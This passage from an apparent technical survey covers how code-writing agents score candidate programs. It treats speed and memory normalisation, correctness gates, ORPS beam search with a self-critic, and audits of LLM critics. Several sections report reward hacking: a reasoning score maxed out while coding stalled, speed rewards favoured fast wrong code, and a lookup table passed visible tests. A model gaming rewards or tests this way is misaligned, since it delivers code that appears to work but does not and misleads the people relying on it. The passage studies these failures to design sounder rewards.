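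An agent that ranks correct programs for one task by speed alone doesn't need to scale their runtimes, since dividing them all by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Scaling matters when the agent adds speed to other measurements or sets a threshold. One common method gives the fastest candidate 1 and the slowest 0. If there are two candidates, taking 65 and 66 milliseconds, they score 1 and 0 even though the difference is probably noise. With a baseline of 100 milliseconds and a reference of 50, the formula above gives them 0.70 and 0.68.

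The baseline can be the existing function or the agent's first working program. A fast reference is harder to find. Jing and colleagues replaced the expert programs with GPT-5.4's solutions on tasks it solved correctly. The model trained this way averaged 36.5% efficiency on held-out tasks, compared with 38.6% with expert references, counting failed tasks as zero. A strong model's solution may be a workable substitute when no expert program is available.

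### Combining speed with correctness

An agent can score a program by averaging the share of tests it passes with its speed score, or by applying a correctness gate, which gives credit for speed only to programs that pass every test.

| Program | Tests passed | Speed score | Equal-weight average | Score with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
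| C | 10 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The average selects A, which is wrong. The gate ranks the programs C, B, A.

Putting less weight on speed is only a partial fix. If w is the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on tests, A still beats C whenever w is above 0.25. Adding tests can make the weighted sum more likely to choose a program with a rare bug. If A failed one test out of 100, it would lose only 0.01 for correctness and would beat C at any w above about 0.03.

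Scoring correctness as all or nothing avoids this. A's correctness becomes 0, its average drops to 0.50, and no wrong program can outrank a correct one as long as speed has at most half the weight. But failing programs still score higher if they are faster. If no attempt has passed yet, a search using this score may build on a program that returns an answer immediately rather than one that is slower but nearly right.

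Chambon and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two signals while training the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that met each standard. Speed is ranked against human solutions.

| Reward during training | Tests | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Original | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
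| Average runtime, if correct | Original | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Correctness only | Extended | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Average runtime, if correct | Extended | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Correctness plus speed | Extended | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Gate, then a continuous speed score | Extended | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| Gate, then pass/fail on speed | Extended | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Single pass/fail for both | Extended | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
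| Speed only | Extended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding runtime to the reward had little effect on the original tests. On the extended tests, it improved speed slightly but reduced correctness. These rewards already gave incorrect programs no credit for speed, so that gate alone was not enough. The large gains came from ranking each program against human solutions on the same test and setting a pass mark at the fastest 30%.

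Training with the additive reward produced faster programs than correctness-only training, but correctness was about 11 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute this drop to partial credit for fast, wrong code. The drop was much smaller for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta. CWM was correct 68.3% of the time with the additive reward and 70.2% with the single pass/fail reward, and its programs were almost equally fast with either.

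Pass/fail speed scores worked better than continuous ones. Chambon and colleagues think this is because coarser scores keep some timing noise out of training. An agent can use the same idea by treating programs as tied when their times differ by less than the noise. The single pass/fail reward suits an agent less well, because a correct but slow program gets the same score as a wrong one. If no candidate is fast enough, the agent can't use the score to pick a correct program over a wrong one.

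The same experiments indicate how much selection could achieve without training for speed. For 41.1% of problems, at least one of ten programs from the model trained only for correctness on the original tests was correct and in the fastest half. A single program from the best speed-trained model met that standard 31.3% of the time. Perfect selection among the first model's ten programs would therefore beat one attempt by the speed-trained model, but it would require an oracle for correctness and very accurate timing.

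### Scoring programs that fail

A strict gate gives every failing program the same score, which leaves a search with nothing to go on until one passes. Jing and colleagues fill this gap with a staged reward. A response with no usable code gets −0.05, code that doesn't compile gets 0, code that crashes gets 0.05, and code that runs but gives a wrong answer gets 0.10. A correct program gets

R = max(0.15, E + 0.16 if faster than the baseline + 0.10 if at least as fast as the reference)

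In the earlier example, with a baseline of 10 seconds and a reference of 2, a correct program that takes 12 seconds scores 0.15, which is still higher than any wrong program's score. A correct program scores 0.91 if it takes 4 seconds and 1.26 if it takes 2.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with this staged reward and tested it on 306 tasks in six programming languages. The share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, and 15.0% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline. With a correctness-only reward, 50.0% of programs were correct, but 36.6% of those were no faster than the baseline. With a runtime-only reward, 37.9% were correct.

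It is less clear which parts of the formula matter. Removing either of the speed bonuses, or the scores for failed programs, lowered the share of correct programs to about 40%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a bonus of 0.10. Jing and colleagues caution that these comparisons cannot establish that every part is necessary.

An agent with fixed weights can use the stages to rank failed attempts, but the order is only a rough guide. A program that crashes because of a missing import may need one more line, while a program that runs and returns wrong answers may need a different algorithm. Within the last stage, the agent can rank programs by the share of tests they pass.

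A gate also lets through any wrong program that its tests don't catch, and rewarding speed makes these gaps more harmful. Wrong programs are often fast because they skip necessary work. In the earlier task of adding the odd numbers in even positions, the program that never checks for odd numbers does less work than a correct one. If both pass the visible tests, the wrong program gets the higher speed score.

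Chambon and colleagues strengthened the correctness tests before they rewarded speed. On a sample of 257 problems, an average of 8.3% of the programs known to be wrong passed the original tests, and 2.1% still passed after the team added new ones. Before any filtering, the new tests also rejected about 10% of the programs labelled correct. Some of those programs had real bugs, while others failed because the new tests were invalid or too slow.

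### Rewarding memory directly

*CoRe-Code* (2026) describes a training method with an explicit memory reward. The system runs a group of programs for the same task and measures their memory use with psutil, a Python monitoring package. The lowest memory use among the programs that pass every test becomes the target, and a passing program's reward increases as its memory use approaches that target. Programs that fail any test get no memory reward.

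Suppose three passing programs use 40, 60 and 200 MB, and a failing one uses 10 MB. The target is 40 MB, because the failing program doesn't count. An agent could apply this rule to its own candidates without an expert reference. But the target depends on those candidates, so if every passing program wastes memory, the least wasteful one still meets it, and a lone passing program always does. This doesn't change which program the agent selects, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the agent should keep searching.

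Memory measurements need large inputs for the same reason timings do. A Python process uses several megabytes before it runs any of the program's code, and this overhead can hide the difference between two algorithms on a short list.

The memory integral is harder to interpret because it also depends on runtime. Jing and colleagues tested their speed-trained model on EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark, using problems that both it and the original model solved. Execution time improved by 3.9% and the memory integral by 4.3%, although the training reward did not include memory. A program that uses the same memory for 3.9% less time has a 3.9% smaller integral, so shorter runs could account for nearly all of the memory gain. Reporting peak memory alongside the integral would show whether the programs used less memory.

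### The weighted sum in ORPS

ORPS combines its measurements by addition. For a program with measurements m_1, …, m_M, the outcome reward is

ω = Σ (k = 1 to M) β_k × normalize(m_k)

Correctness is one of these measurements, alongside speed, page faults and code complexity, and β_k is the weight on each. The formula does not require a program to be correct, so a wrong program that is fast and short could outscore a correct one, depending on the weights. Yu and colleagues do not give the individual weights in the paper, so it is hard to judge how often this could happen.

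An appendix reports separate experiments that rewarded only one measurement at a time: syntax-tree size, the two control-flow scores, execution speed, instruction count, mispredicted branches and page faults. In each case the rewarded measurement improved and others got much worse. Rewarding simpler code often made programs slower, possibly because efficient algorithms can need more loops and conditions. Rewarding speed often produced obscure or redundant code.

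Chambon and colleagues saw a similar side effect of rewarding speed. Their trained models tended to remove class wrappers and other interface code that slowed the programs slightly but that some test systems needed.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a reward should combine several measurements. Their experiment is good evidence that the measurements conflict, but it does not establish how to weight them. A user who knows the requirements can avoid some of the weighting by setting limits, such as by asking for the fastest correct program that uses less than 100 MB.

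The paper's main efficiency result is a 42.2% average reduction in running time. Across the 15 comparisons with chain-of-thought prompting in its main results, the average reduction is about 43% when ORPS had the benchmark tests and 30% when it used model-written tests. For best-of-N, also without the benchmark tests, it is 17%. With model-written tests, ORPS therefore produced clearly faster programs than best-of-N but had almost no advantage in correctness. Best-of-N selected programs by their test results and ignored speed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the speed score from that of the search.

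Yu and colleagues also expect these rewards to lead models from brute-force solutions to better algorithms. Chambon and colleagues found mostly smaller improvements. They had another model classify 174 pairs of programs, each with one from a speed-trained model and one from a correctness-trained model. The speed-trained model's program was faster because of its input and output handling in 47% of the pairs, and because of small savings such as tighter loops in 34%. It was faster because of an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size in only 13%.

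## Adding the model's own critique to the execution score

Tests and timings can show that a program failed or ran slowly, but not why, and they cover only the inputs the agent tried. ORPS therefore adds a second score from the model's critique of its own attempt. Yu and colleagues combine the two scores into one number and use it to decide which attempts to develop further.

### One round of ORPS

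ORPS stores each attempt as a state with six parts:

s_t = (R_t, C_t, F_t, ω_t, k_t, ρ_t)

R_t is the reasoning so far, C_t the program, F_t the execution feedback and ω_t the outcome reward. The last two parts come from the critic: k_t is the text of the critique, and ρ_t is the process reward, a number the critic gives after writing it. The search begins with only the problem description and repeats these steps for up to T rounds:

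1. For each state in the beam, the model writes N candidates, each with new reasoning and a new program. A candidate may repair a bug or try a different approach, such as a loop in place of recursion.
2. The agent runs each program on the tests, profiles it and computes ω.
3. The same model, now prompted as a critic, writes a critique and gives the score ρ.
4. The agent computes a step score, q = αρ + βω, where α + β = 1.
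5. The K candidates with the highest step scores become the next beam.

The critique's score helps decide which programs the search keeps. The critique also stays in the text that the model reads in the next round, so its wording influences how the model revises those programs.

The search ends early if a state in the beam is complete. Otherwise it returns the best chain from the last beam. In the published algorithm, each beam contains only candidates from the latest round, so a good program from round two is dropped even if everything in round three is worse. An agent can avoid this by saving the best program so far.

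### Settings and cost

*Outcome-Refining Process Supervision for Code Generation* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the ORPS paper, lists 20 candidates per state (N), a beam width of three (K) and five rounds (T). Each problem has at most 15 tests. In the published version, α and β are both 0.5.

Every candidate needs one model call to write it and another to critique it. Yu and colleagues give the total number of calls as

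2N(KT + 1) = 2 × 20 × (3 × 5 + 1) = 640

This formula counts one expansion of the problem description, followed by five rounds that each expand three states. In the algorithm as written, however, expanding the problem description is the first of the five rounds. That leaves four rounds that expand three states each, for a total of 2N(K(T − 1) + 1) = 520 calls and 260 programs. Running each program on 15 tests takes 3,900 test runs. If every run reached the five-second limit and the agent ran them one at a time, they would take almost five and a half hours, but most programs finish much sooner and an agent can run many in parallel.

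Half of the model calls go to the critic. Without it, the agent could try twice as many programs for the same number of calls, so the critique is worth including only if it improves the search more than those extra programs would.

### What the critic sees and returns

The critic receives the reasoning, the program and the execution feedback. In the published algorithm, the agent also adds the outcome reward ω to the text before calling the critic, so the critic can use it when setting ρ.

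Yu and colleagues give an example from LBPP in which the task is to split a list of integers greater than 1 into as few groups as possible, so that the numbers in each group share a divisor greater than 1. The model's first program puts each number into the first group whose latest member shares a factor with it. The critic lists tests 5, 8 and 10 as failed, marks the nested loops as a problem, and gives the program a score of 3. It recommends sorting the numbers first, making the code clearer, and adding special handling for empty and single-element lists.

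The critique missed the cause of the error. Given [2, 6, 9], the program puts all three numbers in one group, because 6 shares a factor with 2 and 9 shares a factor with 6. No number greater than 1 divides all three, so the right answer is two groups. According to the critique, however, the method ensured a common divisor in every group. The revised program sorts the list but still compares each number only with the latest member of a group, so it also returns 1 for [2, 6, 9]. Yu and colleagues nevertheless present the revision as correct. The special handling of empty and single-element lists changed nothing either, since the first program already handled them correctly.

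Much of this critique repeats the execution score. Test failures, code complexity and speed all count towards ω already. As a simple model, suppose that half of ρ follows ω and the other half is a separate judgement π, so that ρ = 0.5ω + 0.5π. With equal weights, the step score becomes

q = 0.5 × (0.5ω + 0.5π) + 0.5ω = 0.75ω + 0.25π

The critic's own judgement then has half the weight that α suggests.

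The two scores also need a common scale. A diagram in the published version shows an outcome score of 0.74 next to a step reward of 4, and the paper does not explain how to convert between them. Averaging these numbers directly would give 2.37, and one extra point from the critic would count as much as raising ω from 0 to 1. Rescaling ρ to run from 0 to 1 fixes this.

*OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, strongly favoured the two extremes when asked to grade programs from 1 to 5. The researchers switched to right-or-wrong verdicts. After rescaling, a critic that gives only 1 or 5 adds either 0 or 0.5 to q, so one mistaken verdict can change the ranking completely. Averaging several verdicts would give a finer score but multiply the number of critic calls.

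### Using only one of the two scores

If α = 0, ORPS selects programs by outcome reward alone. Yu and colleagues compare this to best-of-N on a tree. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* describes a recent example without the tree. In ORPS, the critic still has influence when α = 0 because its text guides the next attempt.

If β = 0, the combined score depends only on the critic's score. Yu and colleagues compare this to process supervision in mathematics, but the comparison is loose because the ORPS critic is still given the results of running the program.

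The algorithm in the first version of the paper is the β = 0 case. It has no outcome reward and ranks states by the critic's score alone. Both versions report the same average improvements in correctness and running time, so these figures are not evidence that adding ω improved selection. The later version may just describe the original system more fully.

Yu and colleagues report no experiment that varies the weights or removes only the critic's score. The closest evidence comes from running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LBPP without the benchmark's tests. Removing execution feedback from the framework lowered Pass@1 from 59.9% to 43.8%, while removing only the in-depth reasoning lowered it to 55.6%. Execution feedback therefore contributed much more than the in-depth reasoning, but it remains unclear whether the critic's score helped or only its text.

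### When the critic outweighs the tests

Suppose program X has a process reward of 0.9 and an outcome reward of 0.5, while program Y has 0.4 and 0.9. To keep the example simple, let the outcome reward be the share of tests passed. With equal weights, the agent prefers X:

q_X = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

q_Y = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

If α is 0.25, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.775, so the agent prefers Y. The order changes at α = 4/9 (about 0.44). The published α is only slightly higher, so a small decrease in this untested parameter would reverse the choice.

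The formula does not support Yu and colleagues' claim that the hybrid score "prevents reward hacking". With equal weights, if the critic raises ρ by 0.2 and ω stays fixed, q rises by 0.1. In the example, X wins because its critique score is high, even though it fails half of its tests.

The claim still has some merit. Because the critic sees the test results, it should be less likely to accept a failing program as working. Fixed weights also keep the model from learning what the critic scores highly. But this protection is strongest when ρ closely follows ω, which is when the critic adds little information. To be useful, the critic must exercise some separate judgement, which also allows it to be too generous.

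Selecting candidates by score favours programs that the critic has overrated, even if none was written to exploit the critic. Suppose the 60 candidates in a full round are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest overestimate among the 60 will average about 0.23, which adds about 0.12 to that program's step score if execution and critique are weighted equally.

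Choosing X can also be reasonable, because a sound approach may fail half of its tests over one missing import, while a poor approach may be impossible to repair. To check that reasoning affects code, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a better and a worse line of reasoning for each LBPP problem, then write programs from both. The better reasoning generally led to better code, especially on measurements taken while the programs ran. This supports paying attention to reasoning, but since the two versions were written to differ in quality, the experiment does not establish that a critic can rank ordinary attempts, which differ less.

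X may therefore be worth developing further even if it isn't the one to submit. ORPS uses the same score for both decisions, but an agent could use q to choose which programs to develop and rely mainly on the tests to choose its final answer.

### Gates and caps

A cap can stop the critic from rewarding a program beyond what its execution results support:

q = α × min(ρ, ω) + βω

With this rule, q can never exceed ω. At equal weights, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.65. The critic can still lower a score, which is useful when a program has exploited the tests. Suppose the lookup table from the first section passes every visible test and gets 0.1 from the critic, while a genuine attempt passes 80% and gets 0.8. The lookup table then scores 0.55 and the genuine attempt 0.80. But an unfairly harsh critique can also eliminate a good program.

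Another way to limit the critic is to make α so small that the critic only breaks ties. With 15 tests, passing one more test adds β/15 to the step score, while the critic can change the score by at most α. If α is below 1/16, or about 0.06, the critic cannot reverse even a one-test lead.

A gate is stricter, because it gives no credit for the critique unless the program passes every test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, compared a gate with two looser rules while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A separate reward model scored the reasoning from 0 to 1. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the three rules were:

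- hard gate: 1[all tests pass] × (1 + ρ)
- soft gate: 1[all tests pass] + (share of tests passed) × ρ
- direct addition: 1[all tests pass] + ρ

The hard gate worked best on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 training steps, and direct addition worked worst. With direct addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated, which is clear evidence of reward hacking. The score rose slowly with the hard gate, and performance improved steadily. Training probably makes reward hacking worse than it would be in ORPS, where the weights stay fixed.

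The table applies each rule to X and Y.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPS, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | X |
| ORPS, α = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.775 | Y |
| Direct addition | 0.90 | 0.40 | X |
| Soft gate | 0.45 | 0.36 | X |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Cap, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.65 | Y |

The soft gate still selects X because it multiplies the two scores, so a high critic score can compensate for a low pass rate. The hard gate cannot distinguish the programs, since both fail at least one test. It also depends entirely on the tests, so in the lookup-table example it would give the lookup table 1.1 and the honest program 0.

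The main argument against a gate is that tests can be unreliable. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied programs in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. Their model-written tests rejected 47–50% of the correct programs, so a gate would have removed about half of them. The paper uses a weighted sum instead.

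One system generates ten programs for each problem and has a separate 4-billion-parameter model judge three times whether each program is correct. A program's judge score is the share of those verdicts that are "correct". The system groups programs with identical test results and gives each group the highest judge score among its programs. It then ranks the groups, with a weight of 0.6 on the share of tests passed and 0.4 on the judge score, and submits the program with the highest judge score from the top group.

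A single attempt solved 54.0% of problems on the VerilogEval-v2 benchmark, averaged over nine code-writing models. Selecting by tests alone raised this to 58.0%, by the judge alone to 62.8%, and by a weighted sum of the two scores to 65.1%. The best weights on the tests were between about 0.3 and 0.6, and results fell sharply above 0.8. The equal weights used in ORPS are within the best range.

That result may not carry over to a model criticising its own code, because Yang and colleagues trained their judge on about 47,000 judgements that agreed with real test results. Without that training, the same base model raised accuracy only to 56.1% when used alone. The gains were also uneven. For GPT-5, the strongest of the nine models, the full system lowered accuracy on VerilogEval-v2 from 85.9% to 84.0% but raised accuracy on a second benchmark, ResBench, from 73.2% to 76.8%.

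These studies suggest that the rule for combining the two scores should depend on how reliable the tests are. A gate is a good choice when a user has supplied reliable tests. When the tests are model-written and often reject correct programs, a weighted sum or a cap loses fewer good candidates than a gate.

### Whether the critic should see the test results

Yu and colleagues rely on execution results to keep the critic accurate, whereas Yang and colleagues hide them from the judge and combine the execution and judge scores only at the end. When Yang and colleagues added the test results and error messages to the judge's prompt, average accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.6% on VerilogEval-v2 and from 68.3% to 63.7% on ResBench. Accuracy fell for all nine models on both benchmarks.

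The paper attributes the drop to anchoring on the test results. The judge tended to overlook errors the tests had missed when a program passed, and to blame the code when a program failed, even if the test was wrong.

They also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be whether the program is correct, E the test results and R a verdict formed without seeing them. If the judge then revises R into a new verdict R′ using E, information theory gives

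I(Y; R′ | E) ≤ I(Y; R | E)

I(Y; R | E) is the information that the verdict R adds about correctness once the test results E are known. Revising the verdict to R′ cannot increase this information, and if the judge simply repeats the test results, R′ adds none. An agent that keeps R and E separate retains all the information in both.

The inequality does not apply when a critic uses test results to form a new judgement. For example, a critic may trace a failed input through the program and discover a bug that it would otherwise have missed. The experiment also does not test ORPS directly, because Yang and colleagues trained their judge without test results and then changed only its prompt. A critic trained or accustomed to using such results might do better.

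A practical compromise is to call the critic twice. The first call receives only the task and the program and returns a score. The second receives the execution feedback and returns advice for the next attempt. Each ORPS candidate would then need three model calls instead of two, unless the agent requested advice only for the programs it keeps.

Hiding the results does not make the two scores fully independent. Yang and colleagues found that when the VerilogEval-v2 candidates included both correct and incorrect programs, the tests and the judge both selected an incorrect one in 16.1% of cases, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent. A hard problem or an ambiguous description can cause errors in both. The overlap could be larger in ORPS with model-written tests, where one model writes the program, the tests and the critique.

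### Critiques without a weighted sum

The simplest alternative is to use the critique only as text to guide the next attempt, as Reflexion does. A mistaken critique can still misdirect that attempt, but it cannot make a failing program outrank a passing one.

A critic can also choose which programs to run. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a trained critic ranks N candidates and the agent runs only the top k. If none passes, the critic's comments on the highest-scoring failure go into the prompt for the next round. Running fewer programs saves time because scoring a program takes one pass through the critic model, while running it can take seconds. However, scoring errors can waste test runs on incorrect programs or leave a correct one unrun.

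During training, *ExecuCritic* multiplies the critic's contribution by the rank correlation between its scores and the execution rewards, so a critic whose ranking is unrelated to the execution results has no influence. An agent with fixed weights could do the same by computing the rank correlation between ρ and the test results for the candidates it has already run. If α starts at 0.5 and the correlation is 0.2, the agent would lower α to 0.1. This protects against a useless critic, but when the tests are poor, it may also reduce the influence of a critic that is right to disagree with them.

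Comparing two programs side by side avoids the need for a consistent numerical scale. Fan and colleagues found that pairs were better than scores for training a judge. They created improved and damaged versions of the same reasoning and trained a model to prefer the better one, with

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

where s_a and s_b are the model's scores for the two versions. A one-point difference means a 73% chance of preferring a. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 83.7% accuracy on three sets of comparisons, against 69.9% for one trained on numerical scores. On the set built specifically to test reasoning about code, the difference was smaller, at 62.6% to 57.7%, and random guessing would get 50%. These results concern training, so they give only indirect support for asking an untrained critic to compare programs.

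Comparing every pair among 60 candidate programs takes 1,770 comparisons. A knockout finds one winner in 59, about as many steps as scoring each program once, but it gives no overall score to add to ω.

Execution can settle some comparisons more directly. According to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), some recent methods have a model write new inputs and then choose between programs by their behaviour on those inputs. The paper's own system, DiffCodeGen, also compares behaviour but makes no model calls after generating the candidates. If a task has a single right answer and two programs return different values for the same input, at least one program must be wrong, and a critic can concentrate on that case.

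A rubric replaces the overall grade with specific questions. Speed and test results already count toward ω, so to avoid counting them twice, the questions should cover things that running the code may not reveal. For the earlier task of adding the odd elements in even positions, two questions would be whether the program uses only even positions and whether it checks that each element is odd. The program that passed both visible tests without checking for odd numbers should fail the second question. But if the model writes the rubric, it may leave out the same requirement it left out of the program.

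## Checking whether the model's critique can be trusted

A critic is worth including in the reward only if it accepts correct programs at a higher rate than wrong ones, and the gap is large enough to justify the extra computation. A developer can measure both rates on tasks with known answers before relying on the critic elsewhere.

### How to audit a critic

The audit needs programs written by the model that will write the agent's code, on tasks like those the agent will face. Programs from another model contain different mistakes, which the critic may find easier or harder to notice. The developer uses a thorough hidden test suite to label each program correct or wrong. The critic then judges the programs with the same prompt and execution feedback it will have in use. As with tests, its TPR is the share of correct programs it accepts, and its FPR is the share of wrong programs it accepts.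 Some models fail to return a usable verdict, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models that judge code, warns that leaving those cases out undermines the whole evaluation.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, summarise a critic's usefulness as its verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is again the share of accepted programs that are correct. Solver accuracy is the share of all generated programs that are correct. Precision minus solver accuracy is the improvement an agent could expect if it kept generating programs until the critic accepted one.

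Suppose the solver's accuracy is 0.6 and the critic has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5. Out of 1,000 programs, the critic accepts 540 of the 600 correct ones and 200 of the 400 wrong ones. Its precision is 540/740, or 0.73, which is a gain of 13 percentage points over the solver's accuracy.

The critic's accuracy is a poor substitute for this calculation. The critic in the example classifies 740 of the 1,000 programs correctly. A stricter critic with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.05 also classifies 740 correctly, but its precision is 360/380, or 0.95, and its gain is 35 points.

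If p is the solver's accuracy and a is the share of all programs that the critic accepts, the gain can also be written as

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / a

The gain is zero when the critic accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and it cannot exceed 1 − p. A model that already solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 points, and the first critic above would give it about 2.

These figures can be too optimistic when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 20% of the time, so its average is still 0.6. With the first critic, precision is 1 on the easy tasks and 0.31 on the hard ones. An agent that draws programs for each task until the critic accepts one would solve 65.5% of the tasks, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 13. The pooled figure is higher because easy tasks supply most of the accepted programs, but the agent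 submits only one per task. A developer with several programs per task can correct for this by computing precision for each task and averaging the results.

Small audits are also imprecise. A sample of 200 programs from this solver contains about 80 wrong ones. If the critic accepts 40 of them, its true FPR could plausibly be between 0.39 and 0.61, and the gain between 9 and 18 points. Wrong programs for the same task often share a mistake, so the real uncertainty is larger.

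For an agent that runs tests, the most relevant audit covers only programs that pass the visible tests, since the tests already catch the others. In the earlier example where tests had a precision of 0.81, a critic with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5 on the passing programs would raise precision to 0.89. But wrong programs that pass the tests tend to have subtler bugs. If the critic accepts 80% of them instead of 50%, precision rises only to 0.83.

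### Models checking their own answers

Researchers have doubted self-critique since at least 2023. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside signal. Yu and colleagues credit Olausson and colleagues with showing that better reasoning and better program repair are both associated with better code generation. The Huang and Olausson studies, both from 2023, came before most models learned to reason at length before answering, so they provide little evidence about how well current models judge their own work.

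Lu and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, using 37 models from seven families and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. Most of their results on verification come from 21 of the models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each verifier read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about it, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

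The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from models in other families.

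One explanation is that models favour answers that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from similar models. Another is that some models already check their work while solving, so a second check may find little that the first one missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

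Part of the difference may come from how much room there was to improve. A strong model that checks its own answers starts from high accuracy, and its remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Many of the models it checks from other families are weaker and make more errors, which are also easier to spot. The similarity measurements do not fully rule out this explanation, since two strong models often produce similar solutions when both are correct.

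Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements by pairing each of 12 models as solver with each of the 12 as verifier. The solver generated up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. Predicted and actual gains correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank critics, but it is weaker evidence for the exact size of a predicted gain, because predictions can correlate well with results and still be consistently too high.

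None of the nine benchmarks involves writing code. Gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on tasks that depend on factual recall, which suggests critics might do well on code. But a critic that only reads a program has to work out what it does on each input, which takes much of the same reasoning as writing the program.

### Critics that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of error on code. For each of more than 700 programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of algorithm problems with known bugs), they paired a correct program with a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its description, without seeing test results. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a corrected program as well.

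Several models became much stricter when asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also explained the verdict, and 73% when it also had to propose a fix. On MBPP, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 36% to 88%.

The next table uses the HumanEval rates to calculate what each critic would do for a solver with an accuracy of 0.6.

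| Critic | Prompt asks for | TPR | FPR | Precision | Gain (points) | Programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | – | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.73 | 13 | 74% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 0.74 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 38 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation, fix | 0.27 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 40 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 0.74 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 38 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict, explanation, fix | 0.64 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 39 | 39% |
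| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict | 0.43 | 0.171 | 0.79 | 19 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict, explanation, fix | 0.16 | 0.061 | 0.80 | 20 | 12% |

These gains are probably much larger than an agent would get from self-critique. Most of the buggy programs were correct solutions with a fault added, whereas an agent's critic has to find mistakes the same model has just made, which Lu and colleagues' results suggest is harder. The rates also vary between benchmarks. On QuixBugs, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs when it gave only a verdict. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may judge code better.

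The table also shows a weakness of verifier gain. GPT-4o's longest prompt has the highest gain even though it rejects nearly three-quarters of the correct programs, because the gain is calculated as if the agent can keep drawing programs until the critic accepts one. At an acceptance rate of 16%, the agent has to draw about six programs on average to get one accepted, compared with about two for the verdict-only prompt.

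False rejections do more harm if the agent rewrites every program that the critic rejects. Suppose a rewrite repairs a wrong program with probability f and breaks a correct one with probability b. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)(1 − FPR)f − p(1 − TPR)b

If f and b are both 0.3, GPT-4o's verdict-only prompt raises accuracy by 7 points, while its longest prompt lowers it by 1 point. A critic that works well for choosing a final program can therefore work poorly for deciding when the agent should revise. A developer should report the critic's true positive rate and false positive rate alongside the gain.

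Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14% it added a requirement that was not in the task, in 13% it claimed a boundary error, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A model can also correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. When the models rightly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, their explanations described the right symptom in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but identified the right type of bug in only 38–75%. GPT-4o judged the explanations, so these figures depend on its accuracy. ORPS includes the critique in the next prompt, so a wrong diagnosis can misdirect the next attempt even if the score is right.

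Jin and Chen's filter removes many false rejections by running the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests from GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix either fails or behaves the same way, the filter overturns the rejection. On average, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though false acceptances rose slightly for most models. An agent without reliable tests will probably improve less. It can still ignore a criticism if the proposed fix doesn't change the program's behaviour, unless the criticism concerns something that running the program can't reveal.

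### Confidence as a substitute for checking

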